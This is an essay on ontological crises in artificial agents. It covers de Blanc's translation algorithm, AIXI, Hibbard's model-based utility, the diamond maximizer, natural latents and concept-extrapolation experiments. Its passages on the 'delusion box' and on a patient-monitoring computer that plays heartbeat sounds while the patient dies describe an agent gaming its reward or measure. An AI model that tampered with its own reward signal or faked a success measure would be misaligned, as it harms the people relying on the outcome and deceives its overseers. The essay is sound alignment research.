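# Ontological crises as a test of whether a maximizer values its goal

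## What is an ontological crisis, and what could it reveal about an agent?

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal is not well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described how this can happen to a machine. A programmer defines the machine's goal in terms of one model of the world, and the machine then adopts a better model that doesn't contain the things the goal was about. People can go through something similar. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a devout Christian who stops believing in God but still wants to help the poor, and has to work out what to base that aim on.

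Engineers mostly treat an ontological crisis as a hazard, because a machine that can no longer tell what its goal refers to may stop working or do something nobody wanted. The crisis may also provide evidence about the agent. If translating a goal into a new model of the world requires some understanding of what matters about the goal, then an agent that does it well has shown that understanding, which ordinary success at the goal would not show. A good translation would be much weaker evidence if fixed rules could produce it.

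### Ontologies, utility functions and maximizers

An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and properties it uses to model the world. Philosophers use the word for the study of what exists, while computer scientists, as Pärnpuu points out, use it for the way a particular system represents reality. A chess program's ontology, for example, contains pieces and squares but not the opponent's mood.

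A utility function U assigns a real number U(s) to each possible state of the world s in O, the set of states in the ontology. The number measures how strongly the agent's goal favours that state. A maximizer chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an action a is the sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all states s, where P(s | a) is the probability of reaching s through a. Suppose a robot's utility function gives one point per coin. Searching the sofa has an even chance of turning up four coins or none, so its expected utility is two points. The hall table certainly holds one coin, so searching there has an expected utility of one point. The robot therefore searches the sofa.

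Describing an agent as maximizing a utility function leaves open whether it values anything. Economists and decision theorists have proved theorems, such as Leonard Savage's classic one, showing that any agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility relative to some model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cautions that one may be able to fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random. A test for valuing therefore has to look at something the agent does besides maximize utility.

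### A robot that collects coins

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, gave a simple illustration of the crisis. A robot's job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats everyday objects as basic and includes roughly high-school physics, plus some rudimentary psychology for the people and pets. Its utility function takes descriptions in those terms as input, which is good enough for collecting change. Then a prankster replaces the world model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function is written for a list of objects with shapes and colours, but now it receives particles, so it returns an error and the robot's control program crashes.

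The coins are still under the sofa, and the new model, if anything, describes them more accurately. But it has no entry that the utility function could use to identify them. The owner finds it obvious what the robot should do next, but the owner can hold both descriptions in mind and see that they describe the same sofa.

Better error handling would prevent the crash, but a problem would remain, as de Blanc's own example shows. His agent learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. Quantum theory has its own concept of temperature, but somebody has to tell the agent that this quantity is the successor to the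 old one, or the agent has to work it out.

Neither agent has a rule for translating its old utility function into utilities for states of the new ontology. De Blanc proposed an algorithm for constructing such a rule, which he offered as a first step rather than a solution.

### Which agents are exposed

An agent is vulnerable to an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things in its world model and that model can be replaced. Pärnpuu adds that the problem grows with the agent's capacity to learn and its autonomy. Programmers who keep control of a simple system can always adjust its goal by hand.

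An agent that can never give up its ontology avoids the crisis, but its goal can lose contact with the real world. In his article *ontology identification*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that aims to make as much diamond as possible and can only consider hypotheses about universes made of classical atoms. When it encounters the evidence for quantum physics, the simplest hypothesis still available to it is that an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what appears on the agent's camera. The agent's goal would remain well defined, but it would be trying to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the simulation.

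A cleaner solution is to give the agent a goal about its own percepts. The standard example is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, and maximizes its expected reward averaged across all of them. Its utility function therefore applies to histories, meaning sequences of actions and percepts. When AIXI shifts its confidence from a hypothesis about atoms to one about quantum fields, the probability of each history changes, but the set of possible histories and the utility of each stay the same, so the goal does not need to be translated.

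AIXI's immunity to ontological crises also holds for goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, which are still defined over histories, so the immunity carries over. A smaller gap remains, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. A designer can read this as a chance that the agent dies, in which case someone must decide what a shortened history is worth, or as ignorance about what comes next. The immunity also assumes that the agent keeps the same senses, and de Blanc lists replacing sensors among the questions his paper leaves open.

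De Blanc's reason for building agents exposed to ontological crises is that builders care about changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent that cares about the signal may tamper with whatever produces it. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, presents Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's formal version of this worry. They imagine a "delusion box", a device with which an agent can rewrite its own observations. Let p be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let r, which is less than 1, be the average reward it can earn without the box. With the box it can have the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so trying to use the box is worth at least p. Declining to use it is worth at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.6, using the box is the better choice once p exceeds about 0.71, and the agent can bring p arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.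 Hibbard notes that this is not a complete proof, but it is hard to see what would stop an agent that cares only about its percepts from using the box.

Hibbard's remedy starts from an example about his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen and judges to be reasonably happy. He is evaluating his model of the dogs, which he inferred from observation, and because he wants them to be well, he has reason to avoid anything that would give him a false model. He proposes building agents that work the same way. The agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its history, then calculates the utility of that history by averaging over the hidden states the model might be in, weighted by their probability. Utility therefore depends on what the model implies about the dogs, so pictures of happy dogs would not raise it if the model implied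 that they were starving.

But the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can therefore only supply specifications, such as a description or some images of a person, and hope that something in the learned model matches them. Hibbard concedes that nothing may match, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The coin robot faces the same problem. A goal about the world protects an agent from deluding itself, but also exposes it to an ontological crisis.

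### Steering towards something and caring about it

A thermostat set to 65 degrees acts to bring a room to that temperature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can usefully take an "intentional stance" towards it, predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett explains that, under this stance, the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. People already talk about software this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

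A person who cares about a friend notices when he stops answering messages. She wonders whether a visit would help or intrude, and his wish to be left alone counts against going, even if going would make her feel better. She may have thought he needed cheering up, find out that she was wrong, and change what she does as a result. She fits the working definition of an evaluative stance, which is to treat something as mattering, so that considerations count for or against it, rather than merely to steer towards it. Helm draws the same distinction in *Emotions and Motivation* using a chess-playing computer, which selects moves as means to its goals although, in his view, those goals do not matter to it.

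In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) describes caring about a thing as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. He suggests that a computer put in charge of a patient, with success defined as detecting a heartbeat, may install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. A carer would see that the measure no longer reflected the patient's condition and would rush to find out how the patient was. Spivak's impression from working with present-day computers is that they do not care about anything, but he says he does not yet have a theory of care.

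*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) does not accept the distinction. It maintains that, for the purpose of aligning AI systems with human interests, an agent's demonstrated priorities are its values, whether or not it has any experience. On that usage there would be little left to test for, since an effective maximizer constantly demonstrates its priorities.

The narrower usage matters, however, because many people think that values, unlike mere optimization targets, can have a claim to consideration from those who do not share them. Someone baffled by a neighbour's devotion to an old orchard still has some reason not to cut it down for convenience, but nobody owes it to a thermostat to keep the room at 65 degrees. This distinction is also disputed. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that a simple reward-driven program and a human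 brain both act to further goals and that the difference between them is one of degree.

### The test as an argument

Behaviour in familiar circumstances will rarely separate steering from caring, because a well-built device and a devoted person may do exactly the same things. An ontological crisis takes the familiar circumstances away. One can set out the case for using it as a test in three premises:

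1. After an ontological crisis, the old goal leaves more than one translation open.
2. Choosing among these translations non-arbitrarily requires grasping the point of the goal.
3. To choose on the strength of that grasp is to hold an evaluative stance.

It follows that an agent that comes through an ontological crisis non-arbitrarily values something.

The opening premise describes underdetermination, in which several translations of the old goal agree on everything it settled but disagree about new cases. Yudkowsky's diamond-making agent is an example. Before it learns any nuclear physics, its model contains only one kind of carbon. Afterwards it can tell ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds but has two extra neutrons. The old utility function contains nothing about neutrons, so it doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky compares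 this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, who have some parts of a human mind and lack others, and he concludes that settling such cases "decides a value-laden question". If he were wrong, and one translation always stood out as the only candidate, an agent would face no choice and we would learn nothing about it from its success.

The next step depends mainly on the word "non-arbitrarily". An agent that picked a translation at random would have a well-defined goal again, but nothing about the original goal would have favoured that translation. The point of a goal is what makes it worth pursuing to the agent that has it. Suppose the robot's new physics allows "coin" to mean either discs of a certain alloy or whatever people accept as small change. Both readings cover every coin the robot has ever collected, but they classify a good forgery differently. If the point of the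 job is to return money to the owner, the forgery does not count, and an agent that understands this has a reason to choose the reading that excludes it.

The obvious alternative is a mechanical translation rule that someone fixes in advance and that an agent can follow without any view of what the goal is for. De Blanc hoped for roughly this kind of rule. In an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a reader replied that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms seemed doomed, or at least highly premature.

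The remaining premise is open to question, because an executor can understand what a dead man wanted done with his estate, and extend his wishes sensibly to a bank account he forgot, without caring about any of it. The argument needs some reason to think that an agent working on its own goal is in a different position. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the agent values something, which need not be the goal it is translating. A robot that values pleasing its owner, for example, might settle the question of the forgery by asking which reading would please its owner.

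The discussion so far concerns the strong claim that coming through an ontological crisis non-arbitrarily proves that an agent values something. A single agent that did so with no evaluative stance would refute this claim. It would not refute the weaker claim that coming through is some evidence of valuing, which requires only that agents that value something are more likely to come through well than agents that do not. If an observer initially gives an agent a 10 per cent chance of valuing anything, and thinks success is four times as likely if it does, seeing it succeed should raise that figure to about 31 per cent. Under the strong claim, success without valuing is impossible, so the same observation would make the observer certain.

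The factor of four is invented, and the real figure would depend on what else could explain the agent's success. An observer who learned that the builders had installed a good translation rule beforehand would have to lower the factor towards one. A factor of one would mean that success is no evidence that the agent values its goal.

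## Can a fixed procedure carry a goal into a new ontology?

The most direct way to show that translating a goal doesn't require understanding its point would be to write down a rule that takes the old ontology, the new ontology and the old utility function, and returns a utility function for the new ontology. Nobody has a rule that works for every goal, but there are rules that work for some goals, and there is a proof for one family of goals.

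### De Blanc's algorithm

De Blanc wanted to finish the translation before anyone switched the agent on. A programmer would write the utility function for one ontology simple enough to understand, and an algorithm would extend it to every other ontology the agent might believe. He worked through the simplest case, which has one old ontology, O₀, and one new one, O₁.

Both ontologies are finite state models, and the agent never sees their states directly. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a next state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent's sensors give a signal that depends on the next state. Both the move and the signal can be partly random.

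Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of moving from one starting state to each possible next state. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor signal in each state.

The algorithm constructs a map φ from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. The map runs in that direction because the utility function U is defined only on the old states. To value a new state, the agent finds the corresponding old state and looks up its utility. φ may also divide a new state between several old ones. If it gives one old state probability 0.6 and another 0.4, the new state gets the weighted average of their utilities. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U.

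De Blanc set three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should pair each state with its counterpart. If they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to such a pairing. He expected near-matches to be the normal case, because two models of the same reality ought to resemble each other. None of these requirements involves the goal, so an agent with the opposite goal would use the same φ.

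To measure how close φ comes to a perfect pairing, de Blanc borrowed bisimulation from computer science. Two models bisimulate each other if either can stand in for the other. He added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse of φ. To check the maps, one starts in a state of the new model, uses φ to find its old counterpart, lets the old model predict the result of an action x, and brings the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should match the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. A similar check starts from the old model. The sensor signals should agree too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

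"Close" here means having a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. If events happen with probabilities p and the prediction is q, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all the events. It is zero only when p and q are the same. A prediction that gives probability one half to something certain to happen is off by one bit, and a prediction that gives it a quarter is off by two. Writing D(P ‖ Q) for the total divergence between the columns of two matrices, with P as the truth, the algorithm chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this sum as small as possible:

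Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which would require multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The terms above follow his description in words.

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tried the algorithm on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk through an end wall. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four positions have utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc thought the agent should obviously go to the right end of the longer corridor, though he allowed that stopping one step short was just about defensible.

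His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the sum, a method known as hill climbing. Different starting points led to different stopping points, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. This was the φ it found:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
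| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows where φ sends one of the new positions. φ sends each new end to the corresponding old end and splits the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. Multiplying the old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) by this matrix gives its bottom row, so the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should stand at the right end, as de Blanc had hoped.

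The two corridors match less well in the middle. Suppose the agent is in the second of the five positions and moves right. The new model predicts that it will arrive in the third. The detour through the old model gives the third position a probability of only 0.283 and the fourth a probability of 0.715, an error of about 1.8 bits. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the old positions, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. (He printed 0.137 for one entry in the matrix for this round trip, but it should be 0.001. His figure makes the probabilities in that column add up to more than one.) But the middle position of the new corridor returns to itself only about 28 per cent of the time. The goal was preserved because it concerned an end of the corridor, where the two models agree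 perfectly.

The example is also easier than it looks, because the right end has its own sensor signal. An agent whose goal was to receive that signal would have gone to the right end of either corridor without any translation. A goal about one of the inner positions tests the method better, because those positions all give the same signal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, which is third from the left and second from the right. The same φ would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five positions, which is also second from the right, and 0.496 to the middle one, which is also third from the left. The algorithm does produce an answer, but someone who had a reason for wanting the third position might not accept it.

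De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it applies only to finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes fixed sensors and a fixed set of possible actions. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and large ontologies with internal structure. His two corridors differ by a single position, whereas a model built from atoms and one built from quantum fields may have no states that resemble each other.

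### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's diamond-making agent shows how much a rule like de Blanc's would need before it could work on a goal about the physical world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, explains that diamond is a deliberately easy choice. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and counting them involves none of the difficulties of describing human values. The agent also has unlimited computing power and no rivals. If a programmer still cannot give it the goal, the reason is not that the goal is vague.

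The first of two obstacles is that the programmer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, which Arbital calls the problem of unknown substrate. A carbon atom's nucleus has six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something more basic. A definition that starts from the lowest known level has to change whenever physicists find a lower one.

The other obstacle is unknown representation, which would remain even if physics were complete. A programmer can know what a diamond is and still not know how to find one in the agent's model. AIXI's hypotheses, for example, are arbitrary computer programs that predict its percepts. The programmer can interpret the predictions because he knows what signals a webcam sends. The program may contain a simulation that is accurate down to the atom, but he does not know its format, and there is no general method for getting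 from an arbitrary program to a number of diamonds. In one of Arbital's examples, the program makes good predictions by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and starts predicting AIXI's percepts. To count the diamonds, someone would have to find that civilization inside the program and work out its concept of diamond.

The programmer could instead require every hypothesis to be a list of atoms that labels carbon with the number 6 and records which atoms are bound to which. The agent would then count diamond by looking for sixes bound to exactly four other sixes. But this agent can believe only in atoms, and it ends up working for the benefit of an imaginary universe outside a simulation. Arbital points out that an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that thinks such universes are possible but doesn't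 care what happens in them. In effect, the programmer has built an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental, indivisible carbon.

Intuitively, the agent should conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and count those. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem with no candidate solutions at the time of writing. According to Arbital, the problem should also come up long before an agent discovers new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it could easily find a more efficient way to represent diamonds even if its physics stayed the same.

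Arbital's suggested approaches are all mechanical. The programmer could restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language that represents objects and their causes explicitly. A fixed program could then search each new model for whatever fits a description of carbon's structure, or for whatever causes the pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. If the program found several matches, the agent would ask its programmers. But an agent that had learned to recognize programmers as things made of carbon atoms might be unable to find them once it modelled the world as quantum fields.

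A commenter on the entry objects that the whole difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand into one particular ontology. An agent has to learn what a programmer is in the first place, and it could learn this again by the same process under the new physics. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change along with its other beliefs. If the commenter is right, ordinary learning does the translation, and the agent needs no special rule for it. That would support fixed procedures only in part, because the evidence the agent learned from before the crisis does not cover distinctions it could not yet draw.

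Arbital suggests separating two tasks. An agent has to carry the word "carbon" over to nuclear physics, which it would have to do even if carbon had only one isotope. It also has to decide how to treat borderline cases such as carbon-14. A fixed procedure seems much better suited to the first task than to the second.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over from one model to another. It starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, that two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. An earlier post, *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, applies this problem to AI. A neural network and a person might expect the same images or text, yet there might be no faithful way to map the concepts of one onto those of the other, although the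 post's author does not expect the mismatch to be that bad.

In the proof, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and their predictions agree. Each explains how X₁ and X₂ are related using a hidden variable, or latent, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice knows nothing about how Bob's model works, and she wants to know whether anyone could work out the value of her latent from his. To apply this to an ontological crisis, we can treat Alice as the agent before the crisis and Bob as the same agent afterwards.

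Alice can be certain of this if her latent meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that for someone who already knows the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. The latent accounts for everything that the two have in common. The other is redundancy, which means that one can work out the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. In symbols, writing Λ for the latent:

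P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ), and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example in which one person draws a picture of random green and purple lines and sends a friend only the green ones, and the friend adds purple lines of his own. Suppose each picture has just one green line and one purple line, and each line slants left or right at random. The green line is the same in both pictures. Anyone who knows which way it slants learns nothing about the friend's purple line by looking at the first picture, so mediation holds. Either picture alone shows the green line's slant, so redundancy holds too, and the slant is therefore a natural latent.

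A newcomer with no concept of a green line might explain why the pictures resemble each other by giving each of the four possible versions of the first picture a code number, or by using something much stranger. Whatever he uses, we can work out the green slant from it, because otherwise the pictures would still have something in common that he had not explained. But he could also explain the resemblance with a variable that recorded only the green slant, and nobody could recover the first picture's purple line from that.

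The general proof follows the same reasoning. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so they have it in common, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common. His latent therefore determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially accounts for what the two share. His latent is therefore guaranteed to determine Alice's only if hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

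A commenter in the online discussion of the paper stresses that the converse depends on considering every possible Bob. A concept that fails the conditions may still carry over into the ontology an agent later adopts, but Alice cannot count on this in advance.

The result also survives when the conditions hold only approximately, which is useful because exact natural latents are rare in practice. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians will almost always agree, unless the coin is very nearly fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median, compared with one bit for complete ignorance. The theorem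 allows twice that error, so the coin's bias must determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. Someone who knew the bias and named the likelier result would be wrong no more than about 6 per cent of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell write about concepts rather than goals, but their theorem gives a translation rule for any utility function that depends only on natural latents. To assign a utility to a state of the new ontology, the rule takes what the new model predicts for X₁ in that state, applies f₁ to get the value of the old latent, and looks up the utility of that value. None of these steps requires knowing what the goal is for. In the exact case, every prediction the new model allows for that state gives the same value, so the rule leaves no choices to make.

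### Which goals qualify

De Blanc's agent, whose goal is to keep a region at a particular temperature, is close to the ideal case because temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large portion gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the details of one portion give almost no information about those of another some distance away.

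The theorem applies to this agent's crisis only if both the classical and the quantum model predict X₁ and X₂. Readings from instruments in two different parts of the gas would qualify, but the positions of classical atoms would not, since the quantum model may not contain such atoms. Any quantum variable that explains why the readings agree will then determine the old temperature, at least approximately. The agent can therefore calculate which quantity in quantum theory is the successor to temperature, without being told.

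Other natural latents can also be recovered from separate parts of a system, because each part carries the same information. Either half of a long series of rolls is enough to estimate the bias of a die. A small patch of a photograph may be enough to show the colour of a bicycle. If a system scrambles everything over time except for one conserved quantity, an early state and a late state will both reveal that quantity. Diamond probably qualifies as well, at least for ordinary stones, since a chip from one end shows what the rest is made of.

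Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts like these are common. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to pick out its meaning from all the possibilities. They must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word, and different people must have done so in much the same way.

A collector who wants the very penny his grandfather carried through a war has a different kind of goal. The penny's history may have left no mark on it and no record anywhere else, in which case no two independent sources could show whether this is the right penny. His goal may survive a change of ontology, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Some pairs of observables have no interesting natural latent. An exact one exists only where some quantity that can be calculated from either observable accounts for everything the two have in common.

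Even a goal about temperature may not carry over to a new ontology. The theorem assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, the variables that reveal the latent, though they may differ about other things. Agents often change their models because the old one made a bad prediction, and the assumption fails if that prediction was about X₁ or X₂. The theorem also concerns a fixed set of probabilities, which a maximizer changes by acting on the world. Suppose the agent puts a powerful heater at one end of its region. The two ends now have different temperatures, a measurement at one no longer reveals the other, and "the temperature of the region" is no longer a natural latent. A maximizer is also likely to seek out the states with the highest utility under the translation, and some of them may rank that high only because the translation is wrong there. An average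 error of a few per cent therefore doesn't rule out large errors in the states it seeks out.

### Concept extrapolation

De Blanc's algorithm and natural latents both work from what the two models predict. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has long worked on goals for which prediction may be the wrong guide. *Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post from his research programme, points out that a sufficiently powerful AI might model the world atom by atom, and could then drop concepts such as "human" or "money" without predicting any worse. But if its goal concerned humans, something in the new model would still have to play the role of "human". Experiments also can't correct a bad extension of a value, as they can a bad empirical concept.

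Natural latents provide part of an answer. If being human is a natural latent, then a model that explains the relevant observations determines who is human, whether or not it has a separate entry for humans. The designer would still have to make sure that the agent kept calculating who is human.

Armstrong's own approach is concept extrapolation. *Concept extrapolation key posts* defines this as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one, and cites defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields as an extreme case. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he connects it with what he calls model splintering, in which the features or concepts behind a model break down as circumstances change.

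He and his colleagues have tested a method called the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. *Alignment can improve generalisation* describes one demonstration, which used pictures of smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar underneath. A program could learn to sort these pictures by expression or by colour, and the training examples cannot show which it has learned. An ordinary program would tend to use colour, which is much the simpler feature, but ACE separated the two features.

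*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding different concepts that fit the same training examples. The researchers train two classifiers to label the same examples correctly, then show both of them new, unlabelled examples, such as smiling faces with blue bars. They pick out the new examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and train them to disagree there with more confidence. They leave the classifiers alone on the rest. Small accidental differences between the classifiers grow into two distinct concepts, each of which fits all the original training examples. The researchers must assume a minimum rate at which the two concepts disagree on the new examples.

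*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on a goal, using a simple platform game of the same name. The player starts at the left and has to collect a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned exactly the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, barely better than the 55.50 per cent achieved by a crude program that always moved right. In some levels the agent went past the coin and jumped up and down against the right-hand wall.

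The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, which matched "go to the right" and "get the coin". In one version of the experiment, it then pursued the average of the two and reached the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. In another, the researchers proposed showing a person a typical winning image for each candidate and letting the person choose. With that single bit of information and some further training, the agent reached the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

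This is a less drastic change than an ontological crisis, because the agent sees the same kinds of images and only the arrangement of the levels is new. But it does show that a fixed procedure can find the possible meanings of a goal. Averaging them is also a fixed procedure, and it works tolerably well in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then go to the right. It would be much less useful if achieving one candidate goal ruled out the other. The best result depended on a person who knew what the game was about.

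The 2025 work, on classifying images and text, divides the task in a similar way. ACE produces a set of candidate classifiers, and someone must then select the intended one with the help of a few labelled examples from the new situation. One test used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird usually goes with the type of background. With an assumed minimum disagreement rate of 0.5, ACE identified the birds correctly 92.8 per cent of the time and the backgrounds 90.7 per cent, compared with 84.7 and 63.1 per cent for ordinary training. With a rate of 0.1, ACE's score for backgrounds fell to 74.0 per cent, and Daniels and colleagues list this sensitivity among the method's main limitations. They also warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about features that have nothing to do with either concept.

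Armstrong now wants to automate more of the process. An agent would have to recognize that a situation was unlike anything in its training, choose the relevant concepts, and weigh them to reach a verdict. This is still a plan, and *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 31 August 2026) lists solutions to these problems among the programme's intended results.

### What the observer should conclude

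For some goals and some changes of ontology, an agent can translate its goal without any view of what the goal is for. The temperature-controlling agent is the clearest case. If both models agree about the instruments and the gas stays near equilibrium, the old goal already determines what the agent should do under the new physics. The first premise of the argument for the test is false in this case, so seeing such an agent move smoothly from classical to quantum physics gives an observer hardly any more reason to think that it values anything.

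CoinRun is different. The training fitted two goals equally well, and the agent did best when a person told it which one was meant.

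## What settles the matter when several translations fit?

A small change to de Blanc's corridor produces a goal with two reasonable translations. In the four-position model, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" both describe the fourth position. In the five-position model, the right end is the fifth position, but three steps from the left end is still the fourth.

Imagine two robots in this corridor. One guards a door at the right end. The other holds a lamp for a painter at the left end, who needs the light three steps away. A programmer who believes the corridor has four positions will give both robots the same utility function, (0, 0, 0, 1). Once the robots learn about the fifth position, the guard needs (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the lamp-holder needs (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Because the old utility function is the same for both robots, it can't determine which new one each robot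 needs.

De Blanc's algorithm sends both of them to the right end. To keep the lamp-holder in the fourth position, φ would have to pair that position with the old right end. But in the old model a robot at the right end always receives the right-end signal, and in the new model a robot in the fourth position never does. The old model would then give zero probability to something certain to happen, which makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite. The algorithm pairs the two right ends because their sensor readings match, regardless of what the goal was for.

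De Blanc accepted this result because it "agrees with our intuitions". The lamp-holder should stand one step short of the end, an answer De Blanc considered far-fetched. Most readers probably share his intuition because they picture someone who wants to reach the end of a corridor, but the intuition disappears once they hear about the painter.

### Ten positions become a hundred

In a 2013 response to de Blanc's paper, Thomas Colthurst argued that the choice of translation can remain unsettled even when the agent knows exactly how the two models correspond. He expects agents to know this fairly often, since the evidence for a new ontology usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, put a limit on relative velocities and supplied the rule for combining them.

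In de Blanc's example, an agent lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along it as possible, so U(x) = x. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position is a block of ten new ones. The map from new positions to old ones is φ(x) = floor(x/10), which divides by ten and drops the remainder. New positions 30 to 39 all belong to old position 3, so de Blanc's composed rule, U∘φ, gives each of them a utility of 3.

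Colthurst doubted that the robot would really want this. A smooth rule such as x/10 seems closer to the original aim, and it gives position 37 a utility of 3.7. But he also wanted the new utilities to respect the old ones, so he required the ten utilities in each block to average out to the old utility of that block. The rule x/10 fails this requirement, because positions 30 to 39 average 3.45 instead of 3. Lowering every utility by 0.45 gives (x − 4.5)/10, which passes. So does a perverse rule that ranks the positions within each block backwards:

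| New position | U∘φ | x/10 | (x − 4.5)/10 | Backwards within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.55 | 3.45 |
| 37 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| 39 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.45 | 2.55 |
| Average of 30 to 39 | 3 | 3.45 | 3 | 3 |
| 90 | 9 | 9.0 | 8.55 | 9.45 |
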